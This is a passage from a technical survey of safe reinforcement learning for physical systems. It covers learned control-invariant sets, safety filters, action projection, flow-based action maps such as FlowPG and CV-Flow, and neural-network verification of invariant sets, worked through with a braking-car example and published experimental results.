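One remedy is to shrink the learned set. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, do this for a robot arm, using a network that predicts the highest safe joint speed. They accept only speeds at least a fraction $\alpha$ below the prediction. For the car, the learned speed limit is $\sqrt{12d}$ and the true one is $\sqrt{10d}$, which is 8.7% lower. A 10% margin would repair the set, but a 2% margin would not. A fixed margin in metres would work less well, because the error grows from 6.7 metres at 20 m/s to 15 metres at 30 m/s. In practice, engineers have to choose the margin without knowing the largest error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also builds a conservative margin into its learned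 safe set.

A stored plan helps only if it ends in a safe state. If the car's planner plans one second ahead and uses the faulty set as its terminal set, it accepts coasting followed by full braking, because that plan ends at 25.6 metres and 17.5 m/s, a state the set wrongly includes. When the next search fails, the car follows the stored plan to that state, from which it will crash.

Lunardi and colleagues designed a planner for sets with less harmful errors. They call a set *N-step control-invariant* if the system can leave it and return within $N$ steps without breaking a limit. The learned set that excluded all speeds between 9 and 11 m/s can have this property, because a braking car crosses the gap in less than half a second. The faulty set $d \ge v^2/12$ cannot, because some of its states lead to a crash. This weaker condition therefore allows false rejections but not false acceptances.

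An ordinary planner requires the last state of each plan to lie in the learned set. The new planner requires this of a state already known to be reachable, and moves the requirement one step closer each time the system advances. It also penalizes plans that end outside the set. Whenever a later planned state is in the set, the requirement moves forward to that state. The planner always has a solution if the set is $N$-step control-invariant, the model is exact, and the penalty is large enough.

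If the time step at which the robot must be in the learned safe set arrives before the controller finds a new solution, the robot abandons its task and follows a separately computed path to a stop. This fallback works only if the learned set contains no unsafe states and a second processor finishes computing the path in time.

In simulation, a three-joint arm had to move close to a joint limit from 100 random positions. The table shows how many runs finished the task and how many broke a limit. In the remaining runs the arm stopped safely.

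| Planner | Completed | Failed, 2% margin | Failed, 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the set | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Same penalty, with safe stop | 70 | 19 | 8 |
| Strict terminal set, with safe stop | 70 | 22 | 9 |
| Moving requirement, with safe stop | 77 | 5 | 3 |

Penalising plans that end outside the set instead of forbidding them, a common way to keep the solver running, prevented no failures. The moving requirement did best, but its result is optimistic. The simulation assumed that the arm could compute its stopping path within one 5-millisecond step, but the computation took up to 80 milliseconds. The other two planners with a safe stop had about 170 milliseconds, which was enough.

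### What the learning algorithm sees

Training a controller with its filter active can reduce chattering, because the controller can adapt to the filter's corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this for a small quadrotor and started each episode from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. This eliminated violations during training and improved the final performance with the filter. However, a controller trained this way may perform badly without the filter.

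After each step, a learning algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state. If the filter has replaced coasting with braking, the engineer has to decide which action to store. *On-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, need the proposed action. The filter then counts as part of the environment, so the stored data pair coasting near the wall with the slower speed that braking produced.

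*Off-policy* algorithms can learn from any controller's actions, so they can use either the proposed or the executed action. Storing the executed action gives them correct data about the brakes but none about proposals the filter rejects, so the critic's estimates for those proposals may be far off. Cinun and Hu store the executed action and avoid this problem by passing every proposal through the filter before the critic evaluates it.

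Projection also causes a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). At 45 metres and 20 m/s, projection turns every proposal between coasting and braking at 2.42 m/s² into the same action. These proposals all earn the same return, so the policy cannot learn from them that braking at 2 m/s² is closer to being allowed than coasting. With several action variables, the learning signal vanishes only perpendicular to the boundary of the allowed set.

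If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns a function that is flat in this direction. If the filter is part of the policy, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the derivative of the projection, which is zero in this direction. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this factor multiplies both the action's immediate effect on the reward and its effect through the next state, so neither contributes to the gradient in this direction.

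Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on four control tasks. Leaving the filter in the environment often worked better with a deterministic policy, probably because an imperfect critic is never completely flat. The two arrangements produce identical updates when the policy is stochastic and the critic scores only states.

The usual remedy is to penalise the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 5.9 for coasting and 2.0 for braking at 1 m/s², so training again favours harder braking. With such remedies, putting the filter inside the policy performed as well as the alternative or better, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

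Cinun and Hu found experimentally that a vanishing gradient can be better than a wrong one. They replaced the exact derivative of their filter with that of a filter that changes nothing, so no part of the gradient vanished. In an environment very different from the training one, the success rate fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. A plausible explanation is that if going faster earns more reward, the component of the gradient that no longer vanishes keeps pushing the policy further into forbidden actions, where the filter hides the consequences.

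### Filtering without loss of optimality

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter leaves the highest achievable return the same as it is among all policies that never break a limit. A perfect filter only outputs actions that keep the system in the feasible set, and never changes an action that already does. Every policy behind this filter behaves like some safe policy, so none can do better than the best safe one. The best safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so its return is still achievable.

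The result has several conditions:

- Every episode starts in the feasible set.
- The dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- If the dynamics are random, an allowed action must keep every possible next state in the feasible set.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

A learned set rarely provides the perfect filter that the theorem requires. Its false rejections can lower the best return, for example if the set describes only what a timid driver can do. The theorem also doesn't rule out action aliasing. It guarantees that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems will converge on the filtered one, but gradient-based training of neural networks generally isn't guaranteed to converge even on ordinary problems.

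Oh and colleagues trained policies with five random seeds each in two simulated driving tasks. The filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre allowed no violations. The filter that relies on a learned safety value allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods. Both filtered versions earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered methods. In one task, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, apparently because the policy wasted less time on unsafe driving.

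### FAITH

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replace the search for an allowed action with a trained network. A safety critic $Q(x,u)$ estimates the worst future violation if the robot takes action $u$ and then acts as safely as possible. The filter network turns the proposal $u$ into an action $\tilde u$, and training minimises

$$\|\tilde u - u\|^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\ Q(x,\tilde u) + \delta\},$$

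where $\delta$ is a safety margin. With a large weight $\lambda$, this approximates projection when a safe action exists. When none does, the second term favours the action with the smallest predicted violation, so the filter has an answer even if the set of allowed actions is empty. The task policy trains behind the filter and receives only the task reward.

In a simple simulation with a known solution, FAITH never broke a limit from a feasible start and earned nearly the optimal return. From infeasible starts, its average worst violation matched the smallest possible. The main test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of a region representing a person. The table compares FAITH with an unfiltered policy and a filter based on a simplified model of the robot, shown at its safest setting for each task. Each figure comes from 4,096 runs.

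| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | After a push: safe runs | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simplified model | 99.95% | 2,182 | 84.52% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

With FAITH, the walking robot failed in only two runs and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. After a push, FAITH's lead over the simplified model could be due to chance, and its return was lower. The robot had learned to let itself fall away from the person, which counts as safe in this test.

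On a simulated driving task, a policy trained without the filter earned less than half the return of one trained with it. The filter network was safe in all runs, while a direct search over 1,025 sampled actions was safe in 97% of runs and took 18 times as long.

However, the result depends on $\lambda$. In the simple simulation, halving its maximum barely changed the safety rate, but quartering it lowered the rate from 100% to 0.01%. Unlike an exact projection, the network can also return an action that its own critic rejects. Zhang and colleagues state that the trained controller has no formal guarantee. They demonstrated it on a real humanoid but did not report failure statistics.

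## Generating only actions that are allowed

A generative model can limit the policy to allowed actions, whereas a safety filter lets the policy propose any action and then corrects the bad ones. The model takes the state $x$ and a simple latent variable $z$, and returns an action $u = f(z, x)$. Engineers train the model so that every $z$ gives an allowed action, freeze it, and then use reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses $z$.

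Some papers count an action as allowed if it stays within a limit on motor effort, and others if the next state doesn't break a limit. Only a few use a test of feasibility.

### Why gradients pass through the map

For the braking car at 45 metres and 20 m/s, with steps of 0.5 s, the allowed braking rates run from 2.42 to 5 m/s². If $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the map

$$a = 3.71 + 1.29\,z$$

covers exactly this range. At 42 metres the range is narrower and the map becomes $a = 4.475 + 0.525\,z$. In both states $z = -1$ means the gentlest braking that is still allowed, so the policy does not have to learn where the limit lies.

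Projection has a derivative of zero for every proposal below 2.42 m/s², while the map has a derivative of 1.29 at every $z$. In general, the chain rule gives the policy gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right],$$

where the critic $Q$ estimates the return and $\theta$ are the policy's parameters. The middle factor of a normalising flow is an invertible matrix, so it cannot turn a non-zero gradient into zero.

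The signal can still become weak because it shrinks with the allowed range, by more than half between 45 and 42 metres. Policies also often use tanh to keep $z$ between −1 and 1, which weakens the signal at large inputs because the slope of tanh is small there, only about 0.01 at an input of 3.

### FlowPG

Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, built this design with a flow whose layers also take the state as input. They tested it on four simulated robots and a bike-sharing system. The robots had limits on motor effort or power, which depend on the action and sometimes on joint speeds. For example, the two motor commands of a reaching arm had to satisfy $u_1^2 + u_2^2 \le 0.05$. The bike-sharing controller had to distribute exactly 150 bikes among five stations that could each hold 35.

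The flow learns by maximising the likelihood of allowed actions, so it needs a large sample of them. Drawing random actions and discarding the forbidden ones is wasteful, since the arm's allowed disc fills only 3.9% of the square of possible commands. For the arm and a running robot called Half Cheetah, Brahmanage and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through the space of actions. They set the particle's potential energy to zero at allowed actions and to infinity elsewhere, so it stays in the allowed region. Collecting a million samples took up to five minutes.

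This does not work for the bikes, because each station must have a whole number of bikes and the total must be 150. Of the roughly 78 billion ways to give each station between 0 and 150 bikes, only 23,751 are valid. The researchers wrote the numbers of bikes in binary and compiled the limits into a decision diagram, a compact graph that represents every valid allocation and can quickly generate random ones.

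With a Gaussian latent distribution, the flow mapped codes far from the centre to forbidden actions, and the policy could choose those codes. FlowPG therefore uses a uniform distribution on a box, with slightly blurred edges so that the density has a gradient.

The table shows how well the trained flows matched the allowed sets.

| Task | Random codes that gave an allowed action | Allowed actions the flow could produce |
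|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | 99.98% | 98% |
| Half Cheetah | 97% | 78% |
| Hopper | 88% | 82% |
| Walker | 87% | 84% |
| Bike sharing | 86% | 82% |

The last column matters for performance because the policy cannot choose an action the flow cannot produce. On the reaching arm, a variational autoencoder produced allowed actions for only 83% of codes and a generative adversarial network for 98%. Both left parts of the disc uncovered.

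The flow sometimes outputs actions that violate the limits, so FlowPG checks each action against their formula and projects any that fail onto the allowed set. The critic learns from the executed action, while the policy gradient passes through the flow but not the projection.

Brahmanage and colleagues compared FlowPG with plain projection and with a method based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which avoids zero gradients by solving an optimisation problem at each policy update. All three used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, and ten random seeds. FlowPG achieved the highest return on the arm and the bikes, and about the same return as Frank-Wolfe on the other three tasks. It proposed the fewest forbidden actions on every task except the walker, with a tenfold reduction on the arm and Half Cheetah. FlowPG trained two to three times as fast as Frank-Wolfe. Plain projection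 trained faster still, but achieved lower returns and proposed more forbidden actions.

### Training from violation signals

Sampling allowed actions is the laborious part of FlowPG, and the same group later found a way to avoid it. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train the flow on a measure of how badly an action breaks the limits. If the limits are $g_i(x,u) \le 0$, the measure is

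$$\mathrm{CV}(u,x) = \sum_i \max\{g_i(x,u),\, 0\},$$

with a similar term for equality constraints. It defines a target distribution over actions,

$$p(u \mid x) \propto e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(u,x)}, \qquad \lambda = 1000.$$

The target density is uniform over the allowed actions and falls off steeply outside them. A violation of 0.01 lowers it by a factor of about 22,000, but a violation of 0.001 lowers it only to 37% of its value over the allowed actions.

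Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the flow's distribution to the target, known as the reverse divergence. Without the terms that do not depend on the flow, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\left[\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(f(z,x),x) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|\right].$$

Each training step draws random codes and states, maps the codes to actions, and evaluates this expression. The penalty pushes the actions into the allowed set. The determinant term rewards the flow for spreading the actions out. Without this term, the flow could satisfy every limit by always producing the same allowed action.

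These two terms balance when the generated actions extend slightly beyond the allowed set. For the car, suppose $z$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the map is $a = 3.71 + w z$. The map covers exactly the allowed range at $w = 1.29$, but the loss is smallest at about $w = 1.291$, where 0.08% of codes give forbidden actions. So even perfect training leaves a few forbidden actions, although a larger $\lambda$ would leave fewer.

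Brahmanage and colleagues combined this flow, called CV-Flow, with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for acting randomly. They treat the flow as part of the environment, and the critic evaluates codes instead of actions, so no gradient has to pass through the flow, which saves computation. Different codes give different actions, so the critic does not become flat as it does behind a projection, except where the flow errs and the fallback projection is used.

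The randomness bonus needs a correction, because spreading out over codes is not the same as spreading out over actions. If the flow spreads Gaussian codes evenly over the allowed actions, then

$$\log \pi(u \mid x) \approx \log \mu(z \mid x) + \tfrac12 \|z\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\mu$ is the policy over codes and $\pi$ the resulting policy over actions. The extra term discourages codes far from the centre, where the flow has seen few training samples. When the researchers removed it, the policies struggled to learn on every task and proposed more forbidden actions on all but one.

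### From action limits to state limits

A limit on the state, such as a wall, has no formula in terms of the action. CV-Flow approximates one. It collects data with a random policy and trains a network $w_i$ to predict how the action changes each state limit $c_i(x) \le 0$ over one step:

$$c_i(x_{k+1}) \approx c_i(x_k) + w_i(x_k)^\top u_k.$$

The positive part of the right-hand side then replaces the violation measure, and training proceeds as before.

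The table gives violation rates during training for nine of the twelve tasks. The first six rows show the percentage of steps in which the policy proposed a forbidden action, before projection. The last three show the percentage of episodes that ended because the system broke a state limit.

| Task and limit | SAC with projection | Frank-Wolfe | FlowPG | CV-Flow with DDPG | CV-Flow with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
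| Arm, disc | 16.5 | 22.7 | <0.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Arm, thin ring | 97.0 | 95.5 | 24.8 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| Hopper, thin shell | 77.7 | 74.9 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Hopper, power | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Walker, power | 11.7 | 4.5 | 16.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Half Cheetah, power | 46.7 | 9.7 | 61.1 | 34.9 | 5.0 |
| Ball in a 3D box | 23.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Spaceship in a corridor | 23.7 | 89.5 | 59.1 | 39.1 | 12.1 |
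| Spaceship in an arena | 13.6 | 91.7 | 29.3 | 21.9 | 10.8 |

The main version of CV-Flow uses SAC and FlowPG uses DDPG, so the two differ in both the flow and the reinforcement learning algorithm. The column for CV-Flow with DDPG separates these two effects. The new flow accounts for most of the improvement on the ring, the shell and the walker, while the switch to SAC matters more for Half Cheetah and the corridor.

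With action limits, CV-Flow earned returns comparable to those of the projection methods. With state limits, it earned higher returns than every baseline except on an easy one-dimensional ball task, where it matched them. On the task with a ball in a 3D box, Frank-Wolfe never broke a limit but earned much lower returns. On the non-convex ring and shell, CV-Flow ran about ten times as fast as the projection and Frank-Wolfe methods and at least twice as fast as FlowPG. Elsewhere, the speeds were similar.

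A flow cannot bend a solid region into a closed ring, for the same topological reason that it cannot split one region into two. Since the flow generates almost no forbidden actions when the allowed actions form a ring, it must be leaving a gap in the ring, so the policy cannot reach some allowed actions.

The results with state limits are consistent with CV-Flow looking only one step ahead. The ball's controller sets its velocity directly, so one step is usually enough to avoid a wall. The spaceship's controller sets its thrust, so the ship carries momentum, and it still broke a limit in more than a tenth of episodes. The braking car had the same problem when its planner looked only one second ahead.

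### Other ways to learn the map

*Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile, Bernardini and colleagues, 2024) starts from a feasibility model, a function that classifies actions as allowed or not. Actions that make a later violation inevitable count as not allowed. A network, which need not be invertible, learns to spread its outputs evenly over the allowed actions. In a simple two-dimensional test, networks trained with the reverse divergence that CV-Flow uses tended to cover only one of several separate allowed regions. Training with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which penalises missed regions as well as forbidden actions, covered them all. In a path-planning example with obstacles, a network trained this way generated 256 curved paths in separate groups, and 254 of the paths were allowed. The two failures probably lay on the transition between groups, since a continuous network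 has to cross the gap somewhere. The paper leaves training a policy on top of the generator to future work.

The flow in *SAFER* learns from labelled recordings of many tasks instead of a formula. Besides making safe actions likely, its training loss makes unsafe ones unlikely:

$$\log p(u_{\text{safe}} \mid x, c) - \lambda \log p(u_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x, c).$$

A second network infers the safety variable $c$ from recent camera images, and a further term keeps $c$ close to a simple prior. The variable can carry information that the current image lacks, such as the position of an obstacle now out of view. In six simulated tasks, a robot arm had to lift an object out of a box without touching the sides. SAFER had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on each task, but its violations ranged from 7 to 1,707 in 50,000 steps.

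*SAFER* also proves that all codes within some distance of the centre give safe actions, assuming that training has reached an optimum and that a safe action always exists. In its experiments, *SAFER* chooses this distance from recorded data and accepts up to 15% unsafe actions within it.

In *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, Chzhen and Donti (2026) let the policy propose an ordinary action, then correct it in a latent space. An encoder turns the proposal into a code, a simple formula moves the code into a ball if it lies outside, and a decoder turns the result back into an action. Training places the codes of allowed actions inside the ball and those of forbidden actions outside, while a discriminator, a network that learns to recognise allowed actions, checks whether the decoder turns codes from the ball into allowed actions. A non-convex allowed set thus becomes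 a convex region in which projection takes almost no computation. The correction is still a projection, so proposals whose codes differ only in how far they lie outside the ball become the same action.

In a simulated navigation task, the same learning algorithm averaged 167 violations per episode without constraints and 24 with this method. But the average reward fell from 13.3 to −1.1, so the robot was safer largely because it achieved very little. A standard penalty method had 54 violations and a reward of 2.2.

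*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FISOR, which uses a diffusion model to turn random noise into an action over many small steps. FISOR first learns a feasible region from logged data with a reachability recursion. The diffusion model then learns to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those that earn a high reward and stay feasible when inside the region, and on those with the smallest future violation when outside it. In the paper's comparison, FISOR was the only method that met the safety requirement on every task of a standard offline benchmark. Unlike a one-step test, its training signal accounts for all future steps, but both the region and the policy are still approximations.

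### Planners steered into a known set

Some generative planners look similar but do not learn which actions are allowed. *ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) generates a whole trajectory with a model trained on demonstrations. During generation, it uses a formula for the distance to a known safe set to move each planned state into that set. The method had no violations in a simulated maze and planned in 0.06 seconds, compared with more than 15 seconds for earlier planners with a formal guarantee. Its guarantee covers the planned states but not whether the robot's dynamics allow it to follow them, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

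### Forbidden actions and infeasible states

A learned map still produces some forbidden actions. The flows in FlowPG and CV-Flow are invertible maps of the whole action space onto itself, so every forbidden action has a code. Restricting the policy to a bounded range of codes helps, but there is no proof that every code in that range maps to an allowed action. Even an error rate of 0.25% before rounding, as for the hopper's power limit, amounts to two or three forbidden proposals in 1,000 steps.

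A trained policy can produce forbidden actions more or less often than random codes do. In FlowPG's original tests, 13% of random codes for the walker gave forbidden actions. In later tests with the same power limit, the trained FlowPG policy proposed forbidden actions in 33% of steps, although this figure varied widely between runs. For the hopper, the rate was 12% for random codes and 8% for the trained policy. Training moves the policy towards the codes that the critic rates highest. The critic may overrate some forbidden actions because it was never trained on their outcomes, as projection replaced them before they were carried out.

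If the limits have an exact formula, the fallback projection corrects these errors, and the violation rates only show how often it was needed. With learned state limits, the fallback uses the same approximation as the flow, so some violations still occur in the real system.

Even a perfect map can leave the system unsafe if its definition of "allowed" is too weak. For example, if an action is allowed whenever the next state satisfies the limits, the car can coast into a state from which it cannot stop in time. The induction for control-invariant sets applies only if the map's actions keep the next state in such a set.

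### Exact maps for known polytopes

For some systems, engineers can write down a map that meets both conditions. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, consider linear dynamics with bounded disturbances and a control-invariant set with flat sides, called a polytope. The actions that keep the next state in this set, whatever the disturbance, also form a polytope. After moving the origin to a point inside it, one can write it as all $u$ with $a_i^\top u \le b_i$, where every $b_i$ is positive. The *gauge* of a vector $z$ is the factor by which the polytope must grow or shrink for $z$ to lie on its boundary:

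$$\gamma(z) = \max_i \frac{a_i^\top z}{b_i}.$$

The policy outputs a $z$ whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, and the *gauge map* rescales it:

$$u = \frac{\max_j |z_j|}{\gamma(z)}\; z, \qquad \text{with } u = 0 \text{ for } z = 0.$$

Suppose two action variables must each lie between −1 and 1 and must not add up to more than 1. For $z = (0.8, 0.8)$ the gauge is 1.6, so the map halves the vector to $(0.4, 0.4)$, which is allowed. The map sends the corner $(1, 1)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose sum is at the limit of 1. For $(-0.8, 0.8)$ the gauge is 0.8, and the map leaves the vector unchanged.

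The gauge map can produce any allowed action but no forbidden ones, and it has a usable gradient almost everywhere. It needs no training and doesn't require solving an optimisation problem at each step. Tabas and Zhang used it to train a frequency controller for a simulated power grid. The controller was cheaper to operate than robust linear feedback and had the same safety guarantee.

This guarantee requires engineers to know the dynamics, bound the disturbances and compute the invariant polytope in advance. Replacing the polytope with a learned safe set removes the guarantee, even if the map remains exact. For example, with an exact map and the car's faulty set, which assumes brakes of 6 m/s², the car would soon reach a state where no action is allowed.

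## Proving that a learned set is invariant

A learned safe set comes from a finite number of samples, but a proof must cover every state in the set. Each state must satisfy the limits, and its next state must also be in the set, either under a given controller or for some allowed action.

Testing random states is a poor substitute for a proof. The faulty set $d \ge v^2/12$ is not invariant for a car that brakes at 5 m/s². Yet with steps of 0.1 s, a fully braking car at 20 m/s leaves the set in one step only if it starts within about 0.3 metres of the boundary. Of random states drawn from this set, with distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, only about 0.33% reveal the fault, so a test on 100 of them would miss it 72% of the time. Samples can support statistical guarantees, but a proof needs a method that covers infinitely many states at once.

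### What a verifier checks

Neural-network verifiers do this by computing bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use a leading verifier called α,β-CROWN. Its inputs are a function, a box that gives a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, a flat-sided region for the output, and a time limit. It returns one of three answers:

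- "true" if it has proved that every input in the box gives an output in the region;
- "false" if it has proved that some input does not;
- "unknown" if it could prove neither.

The result can be "unknown" because the bounds can be loose. Suppose a network computes $|x|$ as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately gives an output between 0 and 2, although the true maximum is 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Splitting the interval at zero fixes this, because each half then has one term that is always zero. Splitting takes more computation, though, and the number of pieces can grow quickly.

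To check invariance, an engineer combines the controller and the dynamics into a single function, $F(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$, which maps each state to the next. The engineer then uses the same box as both the input box and the output region. If the verifier returns "true", every state in the box leads to a state in the box, so the box is forward-invariant.

### Finding the right coordinates

Many systems have no invariant box. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, give the example of a mass with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, which the controller pushes with a force $u$. The box where both variables lie between −1 and 1 is not invariant, because at the corner $(1, 1)$ the position is at its limit and still increasing, and no force can change the velocity instantly. Every other box around the origin has the same problem.

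A change of coordinates solves it. With the force $u = -2x_1 - 3x_2$, the quantities $y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$ satisfy

$$\dot y_1 = -y_1, \qquad \dot y_2 = -2y_2.$$

Each of the two coordinates shrinks towards zero independently of the other, so any box around the origin in these coordinates is invariant. In the original coordinates, the box is a parallelogram.

The braking car needs curved coordinates. Let $m = d - v^2/10$, the distance the car would have left after an emergency stop. Under full braking, $m$ stays constant while $v$ falls, so the box $0 \le m \le 50$, $0 \le v \le 20$ is invariant. Its edge at $m = 0$ is the boundary of the feasible set. The map from $(d, v)$ to $(m, v)$ is a coupling layer like those in many normalising flows, since it copies $v$ and shifts $d$ by an amount that depends on $v$.

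### Training the map

Song and colleagues train an invertible network to find such coordinates automatically. Their method is intended for an authority that must certify a finished controller and cannot alter it. The network has the architecture of a flow, but they train it without a log of past states or a likelihood.

As with a flow, let $x = T(z)$ be the map from codes to states. The candidate set is the same in every problem, namely the latent box in which each coordinate of $z$ lies between −1 and 1. In the latent space, the system moves according to

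$$z_{k+1} = T^{-1}\big(F(T(z_k))\big).$$

Training leaves the box and the controller alone and adjusts $T$ until no sampled state leaves the box. The *deviation* of a starting point measures how far it strays over the next three steps:

$$D(z_0) = \max_{k=1,2,3}\ \max\{0,\ \|z_k\|_\infty - 0.995\},$$

where $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. Using 0.995 instead of 1 makes training aim for a little slack, which helps because the verifier's bounds are loose. The car in the example has no slack, since $m$ never shrinks, so even slightly loose bounds would prevent a proof. The method is better suited to controllers that pull a system towards a resting point, and all of Song and colleagues' tests are of this kind.

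Each training round uses four groups of points:

1. random points inside the box;
2. random points on its faces;
3. *adversarial samples*, which start at random points and then move step by step in the direction that increases their deviation;
4. boundary points that had large deviations in earlier rounds.

For each group, the *deviation loss* is the average of $D^2$ over the worst quarter of the points, plus 0.15 times the average over all of them. A few escaping points would barely change a plain average, but even one makes the set non-invariant. The total loss weights the fourth group most and the first least. Another term keeps the centre of the set near a state experts chose.

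When no point in any group has left the box for several rounds in a row, the algorithm runs a fresh adversarial search. If that finds no escaping point either, training stops and α,β-CROWN checks the latent dynamics over the whole box.

### From the latent box to the real system

If the verifier returns "true", the image of the box, $S = \{T(z) : \|z\|_\infty \le 1\}$, is forward-invariant for the original system. Any state $x$ in $S$ equals $T(z)$ for some $z$ in the box, and the verifier has proved that the next code, $z' = T^{-1}(F(x))$, is also in the box. Applying $T$ to both sides gives $F(x) = T(z')$, so the next state is in $S$ too.

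The proof's validity does not depend on how well training went, because poor training leads to a result of "false" or "unknown" but never to an incorrect proof. An engineer can easily test whether a state $x$ belongs to the set by computing $T^{-1}(x)$ and checking that every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

### Results on 45 controllers

Song and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning to train controllers for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and an aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in two dimensions. The controllers were small networks, with 128 neurons for the first two systems and 24 for the aircraft. The table compares the volume of each proven set with the volume of a preferred box, whose widths the experts chose.

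| System | State variables | Controllers with a proven set | Median volume | Preferred volume | Range, as share of preferred volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 of 20 | 1.307 | 1.8 | 52–73% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 of 20 | 0.346 | 0.896 | 3.7–150% |
| Aircraft | 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.012 | 51.2 | 0.016–0.025% |

The method found a proof for every controller, but the aircraft sets are tiny. A random state from the preferred box would be in the proven set at most about once in 4,000 draws. The sets span roughly half the preferred width or more in five of the six variables, but they fill only about 0.3% of the smallest box that contains them, so they must be thin and slanted. An aircraft can be well within the set's range for every variable and still be outside the set.

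The 20 pendulum results may also amount to fewer than 20 independent tests, because most of these sets have almost exactly the same size.

A baseline found no invariant set for any of the 45 controllers. This comparison is not very informative, because the baseline comes from a method that adjusts the controller and its certificate together, and Song and colleagues had to keep the controller fixed. Their method was faster than the baseline on the pendulum and the cart-pole but slower on the aircraft, partly because the baseline stopped early.

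### Conditions of the proof

The proof applies to the equations in the simulator. If the real system differs from them, for example because its brakes are weaker, the set may not be invariant.

A proof of invariance applies to one fixed controller, so retraining the controller requires a new proof. A safety filter can still use the set with a different controller if the verified controller serves as the filter's backup policy.

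A proof in discrete time covers only the control steps, so the system could still leave the set between two steps and return by the next. To rule out violations between steps, engineers have to bound how far the state can move within a step, enlarge the set by that amount, and then compare it with the limits.

An invariant set is safe only if it contains no forbidden states, and this needs a separate check. Song and colleagues describe the check but report no results for it, and their training loss has no term for forbidden states. At least half of the cart-pole sets proven invariant contain states in which the pole leans about 18 degrees, past the 12-degree limit at which the standard version of the task ends an episode. The same verifier could perform the check for flat-sided limits, with $T$ as the function, the latent box as the input and the limits as the output region.

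### Training controllers that are easy to verify

Engineers who can change the controller can train it to make the proof easier. Harapanahalli and Coogan choose a polytope, then train the controller to make that polytope invariant. For the mass in their example, adding the condition $|x_1 + x_2| \le 1$ to the box removes the two corners where position and velocity have the same sign. At position 1, the velocity is then at most 0, so the position cannot increase further.

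One method bounds the direction of motion on each face of a polytope and checks that it points inwards. The training loss penalises faces where the bound allows outward motion. The check scales well because it needs only a few bounds per face instead of samples over the whole boundary. The method certified controllers for lines of 4 to 28 vehicles, with 8 to 56 state variables, while allowing errors of up to 10% in each vehicle's acceleration. The largest case took about 25 minutes.

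The method can produce a small set. For a three-variable model of a segway, with errors of up to 2% in each physical parameter, it took 150 seconds, while a sampling-based method took 46 minutes. But its polytope had only about a hundredth of the volume of the set from the sampling-based method. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because their method cannot reshape the polytope during training.

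In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) obtain an invariant set as a result of training the controller. In each training round, a fast verifier computes a box around all the states the system could reach at each future step. The loss penalises large boxes and, in one experiment, also penalises differences between consecutive boxes. For a simulated vehicle steering towards a goal, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. Every state in the step-22 box therefore leads back into it, so that box is forward-invariant. An ordinary box was enough because this controller sets the vehicle's speed directly, whereas the mass was controlled through a force.

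They also found that a fast verifier can bound one controller's behaviour much more tightly than another's, even when the two behave almost identically. The controller with the tighter bounds was the one whose training penalised large boxes more heavily. A proof may therefore fail because of how the controller was trained, even if its behaviour is safe. But training with such a penalty can still end without a proof, because a penalty is not a hard constraint.

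### Set recursion for neural-network dynamics

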